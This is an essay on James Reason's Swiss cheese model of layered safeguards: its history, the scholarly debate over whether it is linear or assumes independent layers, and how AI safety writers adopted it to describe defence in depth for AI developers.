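# The Swiss cheese model of layered AI safeguards and its critics

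## What the Swiss cheese model says and where it came from

The Swiss cheese model illustrates how accidents get past safeguards. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese, the holes are its weaknesses, and harm occurs only when holes in all the slices line up. James Reason (1938–2025), a British psychologist, developed the model between the late 1980s and 2000 to explain accidents in places such as nuclear plants, aircraft and hospitals. It became common knowledge among safety managers, and AI developers and researchers now apply it to the safeguards around AI models.

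AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US government's agency for healthcare research, uses the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. Hospitals have a convention for marking left and right on scans, and they require the surgeon and patient to mark the correct site when they first meet. In the operating room, staff review the medical record again and check the mark. If a technician mislabels a scan of a knee, the patient can still point to the knee that hurts. If the patient is too confused to do so and the surgeon marks the healthy knee, the operating room team can still notice that the mark and the record disagree. The surgeon cuts into the healthy knee only if that check also fails, perhaps because the team is running late and someone reads the form aloud without looking at the leg.

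Each of those safeguards is a layer. A hole is a condition, such as the patient's confusion or the team's hurry, under which a layer fails to stop harm. The layers follow a principle engineers call defence in depth, which is to use several safeguards so that the system stays safe if some of them fail.

In *Human error*, an article in the *British Medical Journal*, Reason (2000) counted three kinds of safeguard as layers: engineered devices such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, people such as surgeons, pilots and control room operators, and written procedures. He thought these mostly work very well but always have holes. Unlike the holes in real cheese, he noted, the holes in a safeguard are "continually opening, shutting, and shifting their location". A check that works at ten in the morning may fail at four the next morning, when the person doing it is exhausted. One hole normally does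 no damage. An accident usually happens only when holes in many layers briefly line up and let a hazard reach a victim.

### Active failures and latent conditions

Holes appear for two reasons, and nearly every accident involves both. The first is an active failure, which is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the system, such as a slip, a lapse of memory, a mistaken plan or a broken rule. Its effect is immediate and usually short-lived. Reason's example is Chernobyl in 1986, where the operators triggered the explosion by violating plant procedures and switching off successive safety systems.

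A latent condition is a weakness that designers, builders, managers or procedure writers created earlier, and that lies dormant until it contributes to an accident. The decision behind it need not have been bad, since any large decision can have unwanted side effects. Some latent conditions make errors more likely, as when understaffing leaves people tired and rushed. Others are long-lasting holes in the layers, such as an alarm that nobody trusts or a procedure that nobody can follow in practice.

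The distinction matters for prevention because latent conditions are easier to spot in advance. A manager can find out today that a ward is short of nurses, but can't easily foresee which slip a tired nurse will make on a given night. Reason compared active failures to mosquitoes, which can be swatted one at a time but keep coming, and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed.

He objected to tracing an accident to the last person who touched the system and then retraining, disciplining or suing that person, a habit he thought still dominant in medicine. He conceded that blaming an individual is satisfying and suits the institution's managers and lawyers. But by one count he cited, about 90% of quality lapses in aviation maintenance were blameless. The same circumstances also tend to lead different people to make similar errors, so removing one person leaves the next prone to the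 same mistake.

### A psychologist, an engineer and an air safety investigator

Reason's work on disasters grew out of an interest in small domestic errors. One afternoon in the early 1970s, he was making tea when his cat began howling for food, and he put a spoonful of cat food into the teapot. *Good and bad reasons* (2020), a history of the model and its critics by Larouzee and Le Coze, quotes his account of the incident. He was struck that the error was far from random, because the two tasks were similar and he was doing both at once. He began recording his slips and soon had his wife and students recording theirs.

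In 1982 Reason and Klara Mycielska published a book on such lapses, with a final chapter on catastrophes. One was the 1977 runway collision of two airliners at Tenerife, which killed 583 people after a pilot wrongly believed he had clearance to take off. They argued that such errors differ little from the ones people make in their kitchens. *James Reason*, a memoir for the British Academy by Pidgeon, Lieven and colleagues (2026), says the book did not systematically examine what organisations contribute to disasters. At Tenerife, for example, a bomb threat elsewhere had filled a small airport with diverted aircraft, and the controllers were struggling with an unfamiliar volume and type of traffic.

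The sociologist Barry Turner had studied British inquiry reports on major accidents between 1965 and 1975. He concluded that large accidents develop over a long time, in systems that misunderstandings and overlooked warnings have already degraded. In January 1987, Reason gave a seminar at Exeter, where Turner taught. In a hotel bar afterwards, Turner and his colleagues suggested that Reason include organisations in his explanation of disasters.

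Reason did so that same year, in a short article on Chernobyl. He distinguished the operators' errors from what he then called "latent errors" in design, organisation and management, which had made the reactor unsafe long before the accident. Reason, who had studied medicine for two years before turning to psychology, described these latent errors as "resident pathogens", like germs that a body carries before it becomes ill. In a 1988 paper, which Larouzee and Le Coze summarise, he drew several hypotheses from the metaphor. He proposed that the more pathogens a system contains, the more likely an accident is. Complex systems can hold more pathogens than simple ones, although a simple system with poor defences may still be more vulnerable. He also proposed that people high in an organisation can create more pathogens than people low in it, and that someone who looks for pathogens can find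 them before an accident, much as a doctor can judge a patient's health from a few measurements such as blood pressure.

The picture of slices came later, from John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer whom Reason had met at a conference on human error in 1981. One evening in 1987, the two men sat in a pub with a paper napkin. Reason was struggling with his next book and felt that he could not explain what goes wrong in an organisation without first describing what ought to go right. "John started to draw overlapping planes, and I put in the holes," he recalled. He said this in 2015, nearly thirty years later, but the division of labour fits what each man knew. Nuclear engineers design reactors with successive protections, such as a condenser to cool the reactor and automatic systems that respond when pressure or temperature passes a threshold. Wreathall brought that way of thinking, and Reason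 extended it to people and management.

Larouzée interviewed Reason and Wreathall in 2014 and concluded in *Human Error and Defense in Depth* (2017) that the model owes its success more to their joint work than to industry taking up a psychologist's theory. Reason later replaced "latent errors" with "latent conditions" on Wreathall's advice, because a decision can leave a weakness behind without having been an error.

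Rob Lee, who headed Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, suggested the comparison with Swiss cheese in the early 1990s. He was reminded of it by a drawing in Reason's 1990 book, also titled *Human Error*, that showed planes with round holes. Flight Safety Australia's obituary of Reason, *The absent minded professor who made a safer world* (2025), reprinted his remark about Lee: "I am indebted to him, because I love the name." Reason and Lee made some use of the comparison in a 1995 book on aviation that they wrote with two others. In 2000, Reason based a drawing on it for the *British Medical Journal*, whose readers knew less about the study of human error than people in aviation or nuclear power did.

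### Five drawings in ten years

The Swiss cheese diagram was therefore a late version of one that Reason had been redrawing for a decade. Larouzee and Le Coze collected the earlier diagrams, and the main ones differ a good deal.

| Year | What Reason drew | Where the holes or failures come from |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Overlapping planes for senior decision-makers, line managers, working conditions, productive work and defences | Failures start with managers and pass through the organisation to its defences |
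| 1993 | A flat diagram of the organisation, the workplace and the defences | As before, plus a separate path from management decisions directly to the defences |
| 1995 | A vertical diagram of the levels of an organisation | One path through human error and another through failed barriers, with two-way arrows between levels |
| 1997 | A row of defences between hazards and losses, with the organisation below | Organisational and workplace factors act on the defences from outside the path of the hazard |
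| 2000 | Slices of cheese with an arrow through the holes | Not shown |

In 1990 most of the planes stood for the parts of any organisation that produces something, and only the last plane stood for its defences. Someone who knows only the cheese version would probably misread that drawing. Reason added the extra path in 1993 after accident reports, including the one on the space shuttle Challenger, persuaded him that a catastrophe can happen without any active failure. A management decision can open a hole in a safeguard directly, without an operator's slip. The two-way arrows of 1995 stood for feedback between levels of the organisation. Reason soon dropped that version, and Larouzee and Le Coze found no later publication that used it.

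The 1997 drawing, from a book for safety practitioners, is the most useful one to compare with the Swiss cheese picture because it includes the cheese and also shows what causes the holes. Across the top, a hazard passes through holes in a row of defences and ends in losses. Reason added a triangle below the defences. Its wide base is the organisation, the middle is workplace conditions, and the narrow tip, which meets the defences, is unsafe acts. Other paths run from the organisation to the defences without passing through an unsafe act. The causes of the holes thus come from a different direction than the hazard, and a single decision in the organisation can open holes in several defences.

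Suppose the hospital in the knee operation example has cut its surgical staff to save money. The surgeon rushes through appointments and marks the wrong leg. The operating team, a nurse short and two operations behind, skips the final check. The 1997 drawing traces both holes back to the budget decision, while the 2000 drawing shows them as unconnected holes in separate slices.

For that version, Reason kept only the top of the diagram. Its only labels are "Hazards" and "Losses". His article explains latent conditions at some length, with understaffing as one example, but the drawing doesn't distinguish them from active failures. A still picture also can't show holes opening and closing. The drawing shows a row of slices with a straight arrow through them, which has since led critics to call the model linear. Reason may well have been right to simplify it for busy doctors, but the drawing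 circulated much more widely than the article.

### What health professionals saw in the drawing

The model spread quickly. In April 2000, five weeks after the article appeared, the safety expert Ronald Westrum told a US advisory committee about a conference at which six speakers in a row had shown Swiss cheese diagrams. He thought the model had become a common language for discussing complex accidents. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, tested whether people who used the model interpreted it the same way.

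Perneger, who worked on quality of care at Geneva's university hospitals, handed out a questionnaire about the Swiss cheese model at an international healthcare quality conference in Amsterdam in October 2004 and put the same questions online until January 2005. Of the 159 people who returned usable answers, Perneger analysed only the 85 who said they were very or quite familiar with the model. They came from 31 countries, and about three quarters had worked in quality management within the past five years. Nine in ten thought the model was very or quite useful.

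The questionnaire showed them the drawing from the *British Medical Journal* with its two labels hidden. For each part of the drawing, they ticked all the meanings they agreed with on a list. Perneger had decided beforehand which meanings fitted Reason's model.

| Part of the drawing | Meaning that fits the model | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|---|
| Slice | A barrier that protects patients from harm | 72% |
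| Slice | A defence that prevents an error | 61% |
| Slice | A procedure that reduces the consequences of an error | 16% |
| Hole | A weakness in defences against error | 64% |
| Hole | An opportunity for error | 62% |
| Hole | A latent error | 33% |
| Hole | An unsafe act | 20% |
| Arrow | The path from hazard to patient harm | 48% |

Most people, then, understood a slice as a barrier and a hole as a weakness in it. Far fewer connected the holes with the two causes Reason gives for them. When Perneger asked where an active error appears in the drawing, 31% correctly chose one of the holes, while 33% chose the alignment of the holes and 28% the arrow. Asked what the arrow represents, 60% ticked "the series of events leading to a medical error". Perneger first counted that answer as wrong, since the arrow ends in harm and many errors harm nobody, but other experts pointed out that the error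 and the harm are sometimes one event, as in surgery on the wrong site.

When asked how to make the system safer, 89% of respondents ticked "plugging a hole" and only 32% ticked "adding a slice of cheese", which is odd because defence in depth relies on adding layers. The question format may explain part of the gap, since respondents who ticked the first good answer and moved on would seem to have rejected the other.

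The 85 people averaged 15.3 correct answers out of 23, compared with the 11.5 expected from guessing. This score slightly overstates how well they understood the model, because leaving a wrong meaning blank counted as a correct answer. On average, they ticked 5.3 of the 11 meanings that fitted the model and 2.0 of the 12 that did not.

The survey was small and relied on volunteers, and Perneger had not tested the questionnaire's reliability. The volunteers were probably more interested in patient safety than most of their colleagues, which would make the results too favourable. Hiding the labels had the opposite effect, because more people would presumably have recognised the path to harm if they had seen "Hazards" at one end of the arrow and "Losses" at the other. The survey is more convincing on active and latent errors, because the drawing marks neither and the labels would have been little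 help. Perneger thought that the 2000 version might have become too simple to be effective and suggested returning to the drawings of 1995 or 1997.

Perneger's summary of the model also departs from Reason's. In it, the holes open and close "at random", and harm follows when they align "by chance". Reason wrote instead that the holes keep moving, and elsewhere in the same article he described mishaps as "far from being random", because the same circumstances keep producing the same kinds of error. The 2000 drawing is compatible with both views, but they differ on how much an added layer helps. Each added layer makes an accident much less likely if holes open by chance, separately in each layer, but may help very little if one understaffed department or one bad design opens several holes together.

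## The dispute over whether the model is linear

The model's best-known critics are Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT; Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher; and Sidney Dekker, who directs a safety science laboratory at Griffith University in Brisbane. All of them call the model linear, but the word covers three separate objections, and a good answer to one may not answer the others. The first is that the model treats the holes in different layers as independent. The second is that it shows an accident as a path along which causes act in only one direction. The third is that its layers are static and passive.

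In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) defines linear causality as causation in a single direction, where event A causes event B and B has no demonstrable effect on A. In a linear accident model, therefore, causes act in a set order without feedback between them. Leveson is not using the mathematical sense of "linear", in which a system's output changes in proportion to its input.

### Whether the holes are independent

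Two layers are independent if the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. Engineers find this assumption convenient because it lets them multiply the layers' failure probabilities. If three independent checks each miss one error in a hundred, all three miss the same error one time in a million. Notes for a 2016 system safety course on MIT OpenCourseWare list random failures as an assumption that traditional accident models make so that analysts can derive a probability of loss.

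In *Applying systems thinking to analyze and learn from events*, Leveson (2010) found the same assumption in the Swiss cheese model. "Independence of the barriers is assumed," she wrote, and so is some randomness in whether the holes line up. Larouzee and Le Coze quote this passage. The 2000 drawing is easy to read as making these assumptions.

AHRQ concedes the picture may give this impression and uses the example of an emergency operation to correct it. The surgeon may first meet the patient in the operating room. A hurried technician mislabels the scan or hangs it backwards, and the surgeon is too rushed to notice. The patient is unconscious, so nobody can ask which knee hurts. The emergency is a common cause, a single event or condition that makes several layers fail together. AHRQ thinks bad work schedules, poor teamwork and equipment that differs between hospitals also make layers fail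 together, so often that only one layer may still protect a patient.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose each of the three checks still fails in one operation out of a hundred on average, but one operation in a hundred is an emergency, in which each check fails half the time. All three then fail together in one emergency out of eight, which is about one operation in 800 instead of one in a million. Someone who inspected the checks separately would not notice the difference, because each has the same average failure rate as before.

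Reason's theory allows for this, since a latent condition can open holes in several layers at once. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist at the Australian National University, emphasises the 1997 drawing in an essay for a volume in Reason's honour. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, treats independence as an ideal, under which all the barriers would be exceedingly unlikely to fail at once. He adds in a footnote that real barriers are "often not fully independent of each other", and that the collapse of one sometimes causes the rest to collapse. He cites his book on the Gulf of Mexico oil well blowout for an example. In his view this "is not the fault of the model". He argues that major accidents happen because the barriers people were relying on were not there, rather than through an extremely improbable coincidence, and that asking why leads back to the organisation, possibly to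 a small number of causes within it.

Hopkins is right about Reason, but the 2000 drawing and Perneger's summary both leave out the dependence between layers. Reason's theory also explains only some kinds of dependence. It covers a budget cut that weakens two checks, but not the case in Hopkins's footnote, where one barrier brings down the next. Even the 1997 drawing has no arrow from one defence to another. The theory also can't be used to work out how strong the dependence is in a particular hospital or reactor, which requires counting how often the layers fail together.

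### Dominoes and slices

Leveson also complains that Reason reinvented the domino model, which H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, published in 1931. Heinrich drew a row of five dominoes, which stood for a worker's ancestry and social environment, a personal fault, an unsafe act or physical hazard, the accident, and the injury. He wrote that "the fall of the first domino precipitates the fall of the entire row", and he advised safety engineers to remove the middle one. Dekker also traces the slices back to Heinrich in *Pure Reason*, an appraisal he wrote after Reason's death, and points out that both men used the term "unsafe acts".

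Leveson treats dominoes and cheese slices as two ways of drawing a chain of failures. In her example, moisture gets into a tank and corrodes it, the weakened metal gives way under the operating pressure, the tank explodes, and flying fragments injure someone. An engineer can remove one of the events, for instance by keeping the tank dry with a desiccant, or put a barrier between two of them, such as a screen to catch the fragments. She writes that in every version of this model, including the Swiss cheese model, each event is both necessary and sufficient for the next.

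Hopkins thinks this is her basic mistake. A sufficient cause is enough to bring about the effect, as long as other relevant conditions stay the same. A necessary cause is one without which the effect would not have happened. The fall of the first domino is sufficient for the fall of the last, but a failed barrier is not sufficient for an accident, because the next barrier normally holds. Each failure is instead a necessary cause, which Hopkins calls a "but-for" cause, since the accident would not have happened if any one of the barriers had worked.

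The MIT course notes describe a real domino sequence, from the DC-10 airliner. The cargo door failed, which made the floor collapse, which disabled the hydraulics, which made the aircraft crash. In the operation on the wrong knee, by contrast, the technician's labelling mistake didn't make the patient confused, and the patient's confusion didn't make the operating team run late.

Leveson's own account of causation supports Hopkins. She borrows from the philosopher John Stuart Mill the idea that a cause is a whole set of conditions. Her example is fire, which needs fuel, oxygen and a source of ignition. Each is necessary, and they are sufficient only together. The failed checks in the hospital are related in the same way. Leveson also writes that it is unclear whether the Swiss cheese picture can represent a combination of failures, which engineers mark with an AND in their diagrams. A row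 of slices seems to represent such a combination, because the arrow gets through only if every slice has a hole in the arrow's path.

Even Heinrich did not think that each domino in his row always knocked over the next. Hopkins points out that two pages after the passage about the row, Heinrich admitted that a person with inherited faults may never act unsafely, that an unsafe act may not lead to an accident, and that an accident may injure nobody. Reason's model does resemble Heinrich's in its practical advice, since both men thought that blocking one step is enough to prevent a given accident.

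The but-for test also has problems. Hopkins grants that every accident has an infinite number of but-for causes, including the fact that the victim came to work that day, and he recommends looking only at those that someone could control. A layer with two holes is a harder case. Suppose the operating team skips the final check but would have found nothing anyway, because somebody had already copied the labelling mistake into the medical record. Neither the skipped check nor the faulty record is a but-for cause, since either alone would have let the error through. The failure of the check as a whole is still a but-for cause, so Hopkins's argument about barriers survives, but an investigator would need more than the test to work out which hole to plug.

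Several of Leveson's smaller criticisms fail when compared with Reason's text. She says the model assumes a single root cause, overemphasizes human error, and overlooks what people did years earlier to make an accident possible. Reason's concept of latent conditions answers all three. In *Safety III* she adds that design errors seem to be missing, but Reason named designers among the sources of latent conditions. She also says there that she can't tell what he meant by a "latent failure", which may explain much of the disagreement.

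### Whether causes act in only one direction

A model can avoid the logic of dominoes and still have no feedback in it. Hollnagel's version of the objection makes this distinction, and it is the more careful one for that reason. In a 2004 book, which Larouzee and Le Coze summarise, he sorted accident models into three groups:

- **Simple linear models** explain an accident as a series of events in order. Prevention means eliminating a cause.
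- **Complex linear models**, which he also calls epidemiological, explain it as a combination of unsafe acts and latent conditions. Prevention means strengthening the defences.
- **Systemic models** explain it by causes and effects that interact and change over time.

Hollnagel's best-known example of a complex linear model is the Swiss cheese model. Leveson, who also criticises the model, rejects this classification. She says she has seen the terms only in Hollnagel's work and in a few places that cite it, and insists that the Swiss cheese model belongs with the older chain models. Hollnagel's description is closer to Reason's, because in both, failures combine and do not simply follow from one another.

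Hopkins replies that the model is systemic because organisational factors are systemic factors and Reason included them. Larouzee and Le Coze also call it systemic, saying that it covers the whole system, including senior decision-makers. Reason still thought of it as systemic in 2008. These replies don't fully answer Hollnagel, because the defenders call a model systemic if it covers the whole organisation, while he reserves the word for models in which causes and effects act on each other. The 1997 drawing is systemic only in the first sense, because no path in it shows a defence changing the organisation.

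Larouzee and Le Coze also reply that the critics attack only the 2000 version of the model and ignore Reason's other versions. This reply is largely fair to Reason and explains the dispute about the arrow, but it fits Leveson less well. She dates the model to 1990, and the passage they quote from her complains about an operator's "unsafe act", a label that does not appear in the 2000 drawing. According to Hopkins, she had also read the 1997 book.

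Reason's 1995 version, with its two-way arrows, would answer Hollnagel best. In it, Reason described an accident as a loss of control over risks, caused by interactions among organisational processes, workplaces, defences, unsafe acts and latent conditions. Larouzee and Le Coze see the talk of control and feedback as clear evidence of systemic thinking. It is also close to the language Leveson uses for her own alternative, STAMP, which explains accidents as inadequate control of a system. But people who use the Swiss cheese model today are not using the drawing that showed feedback, so Hollnagel's objection holds against the model as used today, though not against everything Reason thought.

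In a 2006 report that Larouzee and Le Coze summarise, Dekker argued that people who think of a system as a set of independent parts, with causes that add up in a line, will try to make each part good and neglect the whole. In his 2015 book *Safety Differently*, he traced this way of thinking to Descartes and Newton. He took Newton's third law of motion, that every action has an equal and opposite reaction, to imply that every effect has an equal cause. He argued that this would be a bad guide to accidents because small, ordinary events at work can grow into disasters.

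Hopkins answers that Newton's third law concerns only forces. A finger that pulls a trigger feels an equal force in return, but that force doesn't determine how much harm follows when the bullet kills someone. Newtonian physics therefore allows trivial causes to have terrible effects. Dekker also doubted that investigators can learn much from past accidents, since nobody knows enough about a workplace to predict its future. Hopkins replies that an investigator can identify a necessary cause without predicting anything. For example, an investigator can discover that a working alarm would have prevented last year's explosion, and repairing the alarm should make similar explosions less likely.

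This answers the argument about Newtonian physics, but Dekker's practical worry does not depend on that argument. A safety manager who pictures the layers as separate slices could check every one and still not ask how each affects the others.

### Layers that change each other

Dekker also calls the model "a static metaphor". He argues that it shows the holes as an investigator finds them after an accident, not the slow erosion that produced them. He recalls that Reason once added a mouse nibbling at one of the slices, but Dekker did not think it helped much. *Hot cheese*, a paper on patient harm, notes similar criticism of the model's "static portrait of complex systems" and offers a replacement that keeps the cheese metaphor but changes the layers.

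Reason's remark that the holes keep moving partly answers this, but holes can move without affecting each other. The more serious problem is that one safeguard can change how another part of the system behaves, for better or worse.

Dekker's example comes from hospitals that wanted to stop people from interrupting nurses who were preparing medicines, since an interrupted nurse may give the wrong drug. Some hospitals had the nurses work in a structure like a phone booth, and others gave them bright vests printed with "DO NOT DISTURB". In the Swiss cheese model, each of these measures is a new slice. But according to Dekker, people interrupted the nurses more than before, because a nurse in a bright vest is easy to find. He gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible. The new layer increased the hazard it was meant to stop, rather than just letting some of it through.

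A safety device can itself cause an accident. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe a near meltdown at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966. A piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an additional safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. The sociologist Charles Perrow used such cases to argue that redundant safeguards make a system more complicated and encourage people to take risks. Dulac and colleagues accept that argument but think Perrow overlooked the alternatives. Engineers can often replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, or shape two plugs so that nobody can connect the wrong wires. Adding protective layers, they say, is among the least effective and most costly ways to make a system safe. The Swiss cheese model makes these alternatives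 easy to forget because it starts with a hazard that already exists.

Reason wrote in a 2000 paper that defences can cause harm as well as prevent it, according to the blog post *A Critique of Pure Reason*. The 2000 drawing cannot show this, because a slice can only stop the arrow or let it through, so an extra slice is useless at worst.

Layers can interact even when nothing has broken. In *Safety III*, Leveson imagines that her husband always fills the car's tank before he comes home, so she stops checking the fuel gauge. One day he doesn't fill it, and she is stranded far from a petrol station. She tells the story to argue that people learn the wrong lessons from success, but it also describes two layers of protection against an empty tank, his refilling and her checking. The first worked so well that she stopped using the second, which left only one layer for months before she ran out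 of fuel.

That story involves no common cause and no bad decision by a manager. Reason could have called her habit a latent condition, since it lay dormant until the day it mattered, but that would only name the weakness. He traces holes to unsafe acts and to decisions higher up, which gives no reason to expect that a reliable first layer will weaken the second. The last layer can also strengthen the first. If an operating team tells the technicians about every wrong mark it catches, the technicians may start labelling scans more carefully. Reason's theory is compatible with both effects, and the arrows in his 1995 drawing could have stood for them, but the theory gives no way to predict when either will occur.

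Some accidents involve no failed component. Leveson's *Safety-III*, a later paper about healthcare, compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded shopping mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places but safe only in the desert. A defender of the Swiss cheese model can reply that a hole need not be something broken, so the crowd is part of the hole. That is reasonable, but it makes holes harder to find, because testing only the gun would not reveal this one.

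### No crucial experiment

In 2006 Reason wrote a paper on the model for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, with two co-authors. One was Hollnagel, who had called the model complex linear two years before. In a passage that Larouzee and Le Coze quote, the three concede that the model is "irrefutable by standard scientific methods" and that no "crucial experiment" could lead anyone to reject it. They considered this an academic weakness, but one shared by many other models, including Freud's. They added that nobody had intended the Swiss cheese model to be a scientific model of that sort.

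An experiment would fail because the model fits either outcome. If harm occurs despite several safeguards, each of them failed to stop it, and an investigator can draw a hole in every slice. If no harm occurs, at least one slice held. Saying that the holes lined up therefore only restates that the accident happened, and doesn't explain why it happened on that day or in that hospital.

Latent conditions raise a similar difficulty. Reason noted that almost any accident investigation will find some, and that deeper investigations find more. Finding them after an accident is therefore weak evidence that they caused it. One would also need to know how common the same conditions are in places that had no accident. Most hospital wards, for example, are probably short of a nurse from time to time. In 1997 Reason worried that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards causes remote from the event.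 Young and colleagues warned in 2004 that investigations based on his model could become "a desperate witch-hunt for the latent offenders" when the main cause was an ordinary human error.

The claims worth making are more specific ones that can be shown to be wrong. If an investigator says that a fully staffed team would have done the final check, they can compare fully staffed days with other days. A hospital can record how often two checks miss the same mistake and compare that with the rate expected if the checks were independent. Reason's proposal that systems with more latent conditions have more accidents is also testable, provided that someone counts the conditions before the accidents happen. Any of these claims could prove false without refuting the Swiss cheese model, which is a way of arranging such claims.

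The two sides disagree less on this than their tone suggests. Reason wrote in 2008 that the truth about accidents is mostly unknowable and in any case "less important than practical utility". Leveson argues similarly in her slides for a Norwegian presentation, which the research institute SINTEF hosts, that the question about a chain-of-events model is whether it provides the most useful explanation for analysing and preventing accidents, not whether it is right or wrong.

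Most of the people judging the model's usefulness have a stake in the answer. Hopkins, in a tribute to Reason, suggests that Leveson and Dekker attacked him partly to make room for their own theories. Larouzee and Le Coze point out that safety models are also commercial products, and that Reason worked part-time until 2012 for the consulting company he had founded with Wreathall. We can't tell from these interests who is right. A better test would be to give two groups of investigators the same accident reports but different models, and see which group's recommendations prevent more accidents.

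## How the picture became a usual way to describe AI safeguards

AI researchers needed a way to describe safeguards that each work only some of the time, and they took up the Swiss cheese model while safety scientists were still arguing about it. They differed on the matters that Reason's critics care about, including whether a company's working habits count as a layer or only software does, and whether the layers must be independent or only varied.

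### A list before a picture

People working on AI safety used the principle of defence in depth before they used the Swiss cheese picture. In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, listed seventeen "defense layers" that a high-stakes AI project might use. They included secure hardware to protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), background checks on staff, better ways for people to supervise training, procedures for vetting investors, whistleblowing policies, and backup plans in case everything else failed. He mentioned the Swiss cheese model only as one of several related ideas, some of them nearly identical, that people had applied to reactors, chemical plants, ports, oil rigs and surgery.

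Muehlhauser described his layers as partly overlapping and didn't claim that they were independent. One layer was a set of tools for checking whether people were using the others properly. The Swiss cheese picture can't show this relationship, because none of its slices acts on another.

Many of Muehlhauser's layers would not count as defences in Reason's 1997 drawing. Hiring, vetting and whistleblowing belong to the organisation, which Reason drew underneath the defences as the source of their holes. Muehlhauser made them layers in their own right. This is reasonable in a checklist, since a company can improve its hiring just as it can improve its locks, but it hides the fact that bad hiring also weakens the locks.

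### Five slices for an AI company

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) applied the picture itself to AI in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which they wrote for a wide audience while working at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Their Swiss cheese drawing appears in a chapter on accidents inside the organisations that build AI. The text names five possible layers: safety culture (staff treat safety as a key objective), red teaming (people attack a system to find its weaknesses), anomaly detection (looking for unusual behaviour by the system or its users), information security, and transparency (here meaning making a system's inner workings understandable).

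Hendrycks and colleagues asked for "diverse safety measures with different strengths and weaknesses", so that one layer makes up for what another lacks. Diversity is a weaker requirement than independence, because two different safeguards can still fail together, even if they are less likely to share a flaw than two copies of the same one. For example, red teaming and anomaly detection are very different activities, but both will suffer if a company cuts the team that does them to two people. Hendrycks and colleagues did not estimate how often any two of their five layers would fail together.

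Safety culture fits badly among the five slices. A company that doesn't care much about safety will probably also rush its red teaming and ignore its alarms. Losing safety culture may therefore weaken the other four slices too, even though the picture makes it look like the loss of only one.

The rest of the chapter shows that they understood this. In an illustrative story, an AI company hires a chief risk officer only because regulation requires one. The officer warns that the company's safeguards against misuse are too weak for a more capable model, but the other executives want to release it. After the release, a hacker uses the model to attack a bank. The company blocks that particular kind of help and begins planning a larger model. The officer resigns but can't speak out, because all employees have signed an agreement not to criticise the company. A more agreeable successor approves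 the next model, and terrorists use it to steal nuclear and biological secrets.

The executives' attitude in this story weakened the internal review and the technical safeguards, and made it less likely that outsiders would hear about either. Such an attitude is a latent condition in Reason's sense, although the passage on the model doesn't use the term. The same chapter also gives a real example. According to Bruce Blair, a former nuclear launch officer, the US Air Force once made the locks on its intercontinental missiles useless by setting the unlock codes to eight zeros.

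Hendrycks and colleagues also described interactions that the drawing leaves out. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a tag that helped maintenance workers do their jobs covered the lights that showed a valve's position, so the operators didn't notice that the valve was closed. AI developers often train models on users' preferences, which makes the models less likely to produce toxic language. But users also prefer cleverer assistants, so the same training can make a model more capable and therefore more dangerous. Like the bright vests that were supposed to protect nurses from interruption, this training reduces one problem and adds to the hazard elsewhere.

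Just before the cheese drawing, the chapter includes a diagram adapted from Leveson that places companies within a wider social and technical system. Its list of design principles also has separate entries for defence in depth and for "loose coupling", arranging a system so that a fault in one part is less likely to spread. Readers of the whole chapter would therefore get a fairly full account of how safeguards fail, but someone who saw only the drawing would see just a row of slices, as happened with Reason's article in the *British Medical Journal*.

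Hendrycks went further in his textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), and criticised the model directly. He grouped it with bow tie diagrams and fault tree analysis as methods that explain accidents mainly by the failure of components. A bow tie diagram puts a dangerous event in the middle, its causes and the barriers against them on one side, and its consequences on the other. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could produce it. He raised the same objections as Leveson, about feedback and about accidents in which no component fails, and then introduced alternatives, including her STAMP.

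Hendrycks, who had helped bring the Swiss cheese picture to AI safety, also brought the objections to linear models of accidents to the field. He still recommended defence in depth, which is consistent because the advice to use several safeguards does not depend on that kind of model.

### "Independent" layers

The requirement that layers be independent seems to have come into AI safety from nuclear regulation. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) took their definition of defence in depth from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They emphasised that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". The commission's full definition also calls for "independent and redundant" layers. The paper mentioned the Swiss cheese model only as the version of the idea used in aviation safety.

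Ee and colleagues recommended that developers put "multiple independent measures" in place for the most important kinds of safety work. This makes independence a goal for developers and leaves open whether any of them had achieved it. They also argued for spare layers because an unexpected event may knock out several defences at once. But a spare layer helps only if the same event doesn't knock it out too, so their argument depends on the independence they recommend.

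They were more specific than Hendrycks and colleagues about how to find missing layers. A developer can list the functions its organisation must perform, go through the stages of building and releasing a model, or study the techniques attackers use. The first two methods can account for latent conditions. The list of functions includes how the organisation governs itself, and going through the stages encourages designers to deal with safety early, before weaknesses can lie dormant. The third covers only deliberate attacks.

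When they applied the first two methods to the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023, they found gaps in risk management, in reviews before release, and in monitoring and responding to incidents after release. All of these depend heavily on how a company organises its work. A search for missing technical barriers alone would probably have missed the gaps in risk management.

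The word "independent" appeared again in May 2024, in the interim version of what became the *International AI Safety Report*. An international group of experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote it after governments had agreed on the project at a summit in Britain the year before. The experts described defence in depth as "multiple independent and overlapping layers". The two adjectives describe separate properties. Layers overlap if they guard against the same harm, as a smoke alarm and a night watchman both guard against fire. If the watchman sleeps through his shift because he trusts the alarm, the two still overlap but are no longer independent.

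The phrase describes a good set of layers. Checking whether AI safeguards fit that description requires comparing their failures, as Leonard Dung and Florian Mai later did for seven alignment techniques.

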